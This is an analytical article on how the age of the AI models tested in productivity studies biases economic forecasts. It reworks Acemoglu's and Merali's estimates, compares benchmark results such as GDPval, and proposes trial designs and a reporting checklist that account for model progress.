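Merali used the same framework in the 2025 paper on office workers and forecast a gain of about 20% over a decade.

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 19.9% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 100% |
| Gain on an affected task | 27% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain for the economy over ten years | 0.66% | 19.9% |

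The 175.1% figure starts from a measured gain of 81.3%, the average across all 13 models in the experiment. Merali then assumes that tasks take 8% less time with each further year of model progress, and uses the fifth year to represent the whole decade. That gives 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751, or 175.1%.

The 175.1% figure doesn't fit the formula, because Acemoglu treats a productivity gain on a task as a cost saving, and a cost saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast finishes an hour's work in 22 minutes, which saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% instead lowers Merali's forecast from about 20% to about 7%. The difference between a productivity gain and a cost saving is much smaller in the studies Acemoglu used, since handling 14% more customer issues per hour saves 12%.

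The next table splits the difference between the two forecasts into factors, which multiply to the total.

| Source of the difference | As published | With gains as cost savings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger measured gain | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Assumed future progress | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| No limit on profitable tasks | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Higher labour share | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The largest factor in both columns is the profitability limit, which doesn't depend on the age of the tested models. Merali drops it because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. But Acemoglu also used it to account for how much of AI's effect would arrive within ten years, and cheap models don't guarantee that companies will reorganise their work that quickly. Putting the limit back would reduce Merali's corrected 7% to about 1.7%.

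Acemoglu's 23% isn't well founded either. It comes from a study of computer vision, and he acknowledges that applying it to other kinds of AI is a significant assumption, which he made because he lacked a better source. A chatbot is probably cheaper to introduce than a system of cameras and custom software, so the right figure for language models could be much higher.

Future progress is a separate issue from the vintage lag. Even a forecaster who starts with a study of the newest model could assume, as Acemoglu does in his main estimate, that the gain on each task stays the same for ten years.

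### Is the measured gain really larger?

Only the first factor in the table, the larger measured gain, could reflect newer models. Even that is doubtful, because it depends on how Merali measured the gain.

The 81.3% is an increase in earnings per minute. Participants earned a flat $15 for acceptable work, so they earned more per minute if they finished sooner. Merali divides an increase of $0.56 a minute by a baseline of $0.69, which appears to be the regression's estimate for one profession and task. The whole control group averaged $0.98, which would make the gain 57%.

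The effect on average time was much smaller. People without AI took about 1,600 seconds per task, and people with AI took 101 seconds (6%) less. Adjusting for profession and task raised the difference to 143 seconds (about 9%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Average earnings per minute can rise a lot even if the average time doesn't fall, because very fast workers have a large effect on the average. Suppose two people each earn $15 for a task that takes them 25 minutes without AI, or $0.60 a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other takes 45. Their average earnings per minute rise to $1.67, but their average time is still 25 minutes, so an employer who paid them by the hour instead would save nothing.

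The formula uses cost savings, so average time is the better measure. By that measure, Merali's participants gained less than the 27% Acemoglu assumed, despite using newer models on average. The experiment used different tasks and had a wide margin of error, so this doesn't show that newer models help less. But the result gives little support for replacing Acemoglu's figure with one three times as large.

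### What newer models alone would change

We can estimate the effect of the lag by correcting Acemoglu's calculation only for the age of the models. When *Economic Policy* published the article in October 2024, the models in the two studies, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, were about three years old on average. If each year of model progress cuts the time a task takes by 8%, the saving on a task would rise from 27% to about 44%, and the forecast would rise from 0.66% to 1.1%.

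The next table compares this correction with other changes to the calculation. Except in the first two rows, the figures are rough calculations using Acemoglu's formula.

| Version of Acemoglu's calculation | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.66% |
| With the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues added | 0.9% |
| With Coupé and Wu's average gain of 17% from 45 studies | 0.4% |
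| With models current in October 2024 | 1.1% |
| With those models and five more years of progress | 1.5% |
| With AI removing all labour costs on affected tasks | 2.5% |
| With no limit on profitable tasks | 2.9% |

Correcting for model age raises the forecast substantially in relative terms, but the forecast stays low. Even an AI that did the affected tasks for free would raise it only to 2.5%, because the calculation assumes that AI affects just 4.6% of tasks. The forecast would have been lower if Acemoglu had been able to use the larger collection of studies, even though most of them tested newer models than GPT-3.

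The age of the models might matter more for the share of tasks AI can affect than for the gain on each task. The 20% comes from research that used GPT-4 to judge which tasks AI could affect, allowing for software that companies might build on the models of the time. Acemoglu then counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Many more tasks might meet that threshold with models that can work alone for hours. Correcting for the age of the models in field studies wouldn't account for this, because the share of tasks doesn't come from field studies.

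### Old studies in new summaries

Outsiders often see these results in summaries that leave out the model. *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity*, a February 2026 table from the investment firm Apollo, lists seven estimates from papers dated 2023 to 2025. Its title is in the present tense, and it has no column for the model behind each estimate. Only the entry for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which covers 2022 to 2024, is marked as "early era evidence".

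A column listing the model would help with Acemoglu's estimate, but not much with the others. Six of the seven estimates are forecasts over ten years or more, and they range from 0.07 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Apollo lists the key assumptions behind each one, such as "slow diffusion" or "broad diffusion". The forecasts probably differ mainly because of those assumptions, so the title would be fair even if every forecast started from the newest model.

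Researchers build on older estimates too. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases its "modest growth" scenario on Acemoglu's estimate. GPT-3 was more than five and a half years old when the paper came out in February, so part of that scenario's evidence was at least that old. But the paper has four other scenarios, including one in which the economy grows by 30% a year or more. A low scenario can be useful even if it is out of date, as long as readers don't mistake it for a measurement of current AI.

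In the press, old results can also make AI look better than newer evidence does. In *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, Rogelberg (2026) contrasts a 2023 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which AI raised workers' performance by nearly 40%, with newer data that show little effect. Rogelberg doesn't say which model the study tested. Rogelberg also writes that a 2024 MIT study "found" a 0.5% increase over the next decade, but this figure is Acemoglu's forecast, which a reader could easily mistake for a measured result.

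### What changes forecasters' minds?

No survey appears to isolate the effect of the lag on economists' or forecasters' views. Surveys usually record people's predictions but seldom the evidence that led to them, let alone how old respondents thought the tested models were.

Researchers could measure this bias fairly easily by giving economists a summary of a field study and asking them to estimate what AI can do now. Half of the economists, chosen at random, would also see when the tested model was released and how far it now trails the frontier. If the two groups gave similar estimates, the economists were either already allowing for the lag or didn't think it mattered.

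Surveys show that forecasts can change by far more than the lag is likely to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a large expert survey whose median date for high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, is 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. The estimate for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. In the accountant example, the lag delayed the expected date by 1.5 years, or by 4.7 if the lag kept growing.

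The experts' dates of 2047 and 2116 are 69 years apart. Full automation requires companies to use the technology, and the experts evidently expected that to take a long time even once AI was capable enough. Publishing field studies faster wouldn't change that view unless the studies also showed companies adopting AI quickly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a strong shift towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon. The shift came from a METR report on progress in AI research, which showed that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". Davidson adds that the report rules out some economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks in research, though not the possibility that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. This suggests that even a specialist relying on public evidence had underestimated AI progress. But it is only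 one person's account, and it doesn't mention field studies of ordinary work.

People with very recent data can also underestimate AI. In January 2026, when the best model measured had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concludes that the forecast was much too low.

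Old studies can't explain that reaction, since Cotra used a measurement of a model released only months earlier. Rapid progress may be hard to forecast even with current data. The forecast also may not have been wrong. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original guess, but they used a new, harder set of tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

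### Caution that doesn't rest on old experiments

Many economists would object that their caution has little to do with experiments on old models. In a post that Rogelberg quotes, Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, says that AI doesn't show up in official data on employment, productivity or inflation. Those statistics are also delayed, but they reflect whatever models companies are using, including new ones.

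Another example from the same article is the survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026. Nearly 90% of firms said AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. About two thirds of the executives used AI, but only for around an hour and a half a week.

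Newer models would make little difference to firms that rarely use AI. Suppose everyone in a company uses AI for 90 minutes a week, and a model eighteen months newer makes that work 12% quicker. Each person saves about 11 minutes, or less than half a percent of a 40-hour week, which an executive would hardly notice. The newer model would matter more if it led people to use AI for more of their work.

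This evidence has weaknesses too. Executives may not know how much time their staff save, and a question about the past three years covers both old and new models. Official statistics can be interpreted in different ways. Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer-support study, estimates that US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025 and sees this as a sign that investment in AI is starting to pay off. Knowing which model each experiment tested wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about the whole economy.

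Economists can also overestimate how much AI helps. Those who forecast the result of METR's first experiment with software developers were far too optimistic, even though it tested nearly current tools.

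## Can experiments be designed so that their results stay current?

No experiment's results stay current for long, but a good design lets readers adjust the results for newer models. Randomly assigning people to several models of different ages does this best, because it measures how fast the effect is changing. Tests without human users are much faster, and companies can publish the results on the day they release a model, but these tests don't measure people at work.

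| Design | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, assigned at random | Readers get a rate of change as well as an effect | Fewer people per model |
| A model that researchers can replace midway | The latest results come from a recent model | Fewer people per period, and practice is hard to separate from the new model |
| The same protocol, repeated at intervals | Readers get effects at several dates | A new budget each time, while participants and tasks may change |
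| A commitment to the newest model at launch | The study doesn't start with an old model | Little, but the lag still builds up after the start |

### Several models at once

Merali's experiment with 13 models produced a yearly rate of improvement as well as an average effect. A reader can apply that rate to a model released after the study. The rate can also go out of date, for instance if people move from chatbots to agents, but probably more slowly than a result for a single model.

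The main drawback of testing many models is a less precise estimate of the trend. If researchers expect steady progress and have a fixed number of AI users, they get the most precise estimate by giving half of them the oldest model and half the newest. Dividing the same people among 13 models released at even intervals makes the margin of error about 1.6 times as wide. But with only two models, researchers can't tell whether progress has sped up, or whether one of the models was unusually good for its age. Three or four models may be a sensible compromise.

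The design also needs the older models to stay available, but companies retire them. Researchers should leave out the no-AI group when they estimate the trend, or they will count the benefit of having any AI as progress between models.

### Replacing the model midway

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing medical trials so that the model can be replaced. Such a trial estimates the effect of giving people whichever model is current, averaged over the versions they used. That may suit an employer, who usually buys a subscription rather than a particular version, but a reader can't attribute the average to any one model.

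Researchers can get more from the data by analysing each period separately. If chance decides throughout the trial who gets AI, they can estimate

log(time) = α_p + β_p·AI + error,

where *p* is the period, α_p reflects the usual time without AI in that period, and β_p is the effect of the model then in use. Here is an invented trial that switches models halfway.

| Period | Time without AI | Time with AI | Change |
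|---|---|---|---|
| First half, older model | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | −10% |
| Second half, newer model | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | −20% |

Looking only at the AI users would overstate the new model's effect. Their time fell by 26%, but people without AI also got faster, perhaps because the later tasks were easier. Compared with the control group in each period, the new model reduced the time by only about another 11% (0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89).

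Even the 11% may be partly due to practice, because the AI users had spent months with the tool by then. To separate the effect of practice from that of the newer model, researchers could keep a randomly chosen half of the AI users on the old model for a few more weeks.

Splitting a trial in two also makes its results less precise. With equal halves, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide for each half as for the whole trial, and twice as wide for the difference between the halves. To detect a difference as large as the average effect, researchers would need four times as many people as they need to detect the average effect itself. They should also set the rule for switching models in advance, so that they can't switch just because early results are disappointing.

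### Repeating a trial, or starting it with the newest model

Repeating the same protocol to follow progress can become harder over time, because METR found that developers became less willing to work without AI as the tools improved. Fixed tasks also become less useful, since a task that AI already finishes in a minute can't be used to measure further improvement. Including the previous round's tool in each new round is a partial safeguard. If the same tool saves 10% of the time in one round and 20% in the next, something other than the model has changed.

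Bin Tareaf and colleagues also suggest that trials specify the newest available model when they register, and then adapt. In their data, the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, and the middle half of trials ranged from 6 to 30 months. Months may pass between registering a trial and starting it, so a registration could commit to a rule, such as "the highest-scoring public model on the day enrolment begins".

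The commitment would help workplace experiments less, because most of the lag in the best-known ones built up after they started. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study, starting with a newer model would have shortened the lag of almost five years by at most two months.

### METR's other options

After the trouble with its repeat experiment, METR listed several other ways to study developers, including a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay. Developers may agree to give up AI for two days even if they wouldn't for several months. But two days is too short for large projects, or for learning to use an unfamiliar tool well.

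If researchers set a fixed task, developers can't hold back the work that suits AI best, but the result depends heavily on which task the researchers choose. Developers also no longer work on code they already know, as they did in METR's first experiment, where this was one of the main strengths.

METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to take part at all. METR also expects this design to be less precise. The repeat had about 14 tasks per developer. If differences between developers accounted for 30% of the variation in task time, assigning whole developers would make 800 tasks worth only about 160 independent ones:

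800 / (1 + 13 × 0.3) ≈ 163.

Workplace records avoid refusals because nobody has to give up AI, and researchers can update them continuously. For example, METR cites the figure that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the commits on GitHub. But that figure doesn't show how many of those commits people would have written without it. It is also hard to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a general rise in AI use.

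Questionnaires are cheap and quick, but they ask people to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. METR acknowledges that this can bias the answers, but thinks careful questions combined with studies of how people spend their time could still be informative. Developers in the first experiment mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to check such answers against other data.

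### Testing models on professional work

METR's list also includes tests of AI working alone. A well-known one for office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the US economy. According to Epoch AI, there are 1,320 tasks, and they call for things like documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert ranks the AI's work and a professional's without knowing which is which.

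OpenAI's first results, from 2025, covered 220 of the tasks. The table gives some of the figures from TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. TechRadar calls them win rates, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* shows that Claude's 47.6% includes ties.

| Model | Won or tied against a professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% |
| o3 | 34.1% |
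| GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |

Scores have risen a lot since then. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 set a record when it came out in April 2026. The summary *OpenAI GPT-5.5 GA + agentic coding/math SOTA crushing Claude 4.7* gives its score as 84.9%, but that figure may be unreliable because the summary gets the model's release date wrong by almost four months.

Results for newer models mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses Elo scores, which rate models by how often their work beats other models' work. On launch day, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a score of 1,748 for the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against 1,494 for GPT-5.5. By the usual Elo formula, Sol's work would win about 81% of comparisons with the older model's. The two models came out eleven weeks apart, and no field study could have measured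 the change in that time.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The three are practically tied, since a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Scores are relative to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is set at 1,600, so they don't show how any of the three compares with a professional. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

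A high score on GDPval doesn't show that people using the model get more done. The tasks come with clear instructions, and nobody has to decide what to give the AI or check its answer before using it. Those steps can matter a great deal. In Merali's experiment, better models did better work on their own, but people using them didn't get higher grades.

Presentation may also affect the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that, in the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint tasks but only 14% on plain-text ones. Attractive slides may have swayed the graders, although the tasks probably differed in other ways.

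The choice of tasks matters even more. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as insurance and government. The best model scored 12%. The two tests use different scoring, so this isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 84.9%, but someone who saw only the 12% would get a very different impression of AI at work from someone who saw only the 84.9%.

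Tests like these also go out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test from its main index in September because the best models had nearly mastered it. It added harder tasks, including simulated office projects that would take weeks, and kept some of the material private so that companies can't train models on it.

### What a checklist can and can't fix

For studies that have already tested a model, the cheapest improvement is better reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the model, the reasons for choosing its tier, the configuration, and whether the conclusions fit the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three core items:

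- **Exact model version:** the full name the provider uses, such as "claude-opus-4-7" rather than "Claude".
- **Scope of the claim:** whether the paper is about the best AI available, AI as people currently use it, or one tier. A paper that tests a small, cheap model can't present its result as a finding about the frontier.
- **Reasoning mode:** whether it was on or off, if the model has one.

Researchers can state in about two sentences which model they tested, with what settings, when, why they chose it, and what use their conclusions apply to. For example, researchers at a hospital could write: "We tested claude-opus-4-7 with reasoning on, from 1 to 14 June 2026. We chose it because our doctors use it, and our conclusions apply to that use."

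The test date isn't one of the three core items in that example, although it appears elsewhere on the checklist. A separate specification of VERSIO-AI instead bases rejection on the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two. The test date should be compulsory, because it is needed to measure the lag.

A checklist also needs enforcement. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out that several medical reporting guidelines already require details of the model, but many trials still omit the model version from their titles and abstracts.

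Even a fully reported study may have used an outdated model or a poor prompt, and disclosure can't show whether a newer model would have changed the result. Gringras and Salahshoor also suggest that funders pay for access to stronger models, which would address the choice of model more directly. They haven't estimated how much either measure would narrow the gap, but they plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028.

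### How to read a study of AI and productivity

1. **Find the model.** If the paper says only "ChatGPT" or "Copilot", use the dates of data collection to work out the likely version.
2. **Find the dates.** Note when the model came out and when the researchers used it, and count the lag up to today. Gringras and Salahshoor's free web tool, FRONTIERLAG, estimates how far a paper's model is behind the frontier.
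3. **Check the configuration.** A result for a chatbot may not apply to an agent, even if both use the same model.
4. **Look at the comparison group.** Check whether people without AI, people with an older tool, or the same people at an earlier date provided the comparison, and whether chance decided who got what.
5. **Ask how fast that outcome has been changing.** What AI can do alone has changed quickly. The time people need with a chatbot has probably changed more slowly, and the quality of their work may not have changed at all.

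In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT cut the time for short writing tasks by 40%. The experiment tested GPT-3.5, which is four years old in December 2026, in an ordinary chat window. Access was assigned at random, and the comparison group had no AI, although many office workers now use some.

If each year of model progress cuts task time by another 8%, a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 60 with GPT-3.5 would now, four years later, take about 43 (60 × 0.92⁴). The saving would be 57% instead of 40%. The uncertainty in the yearly rate alone gives a range from 41% to 69%. The old study is therefore still evidence that AI saves time on these tasks, but only a new experiment could measure how much it saves now.
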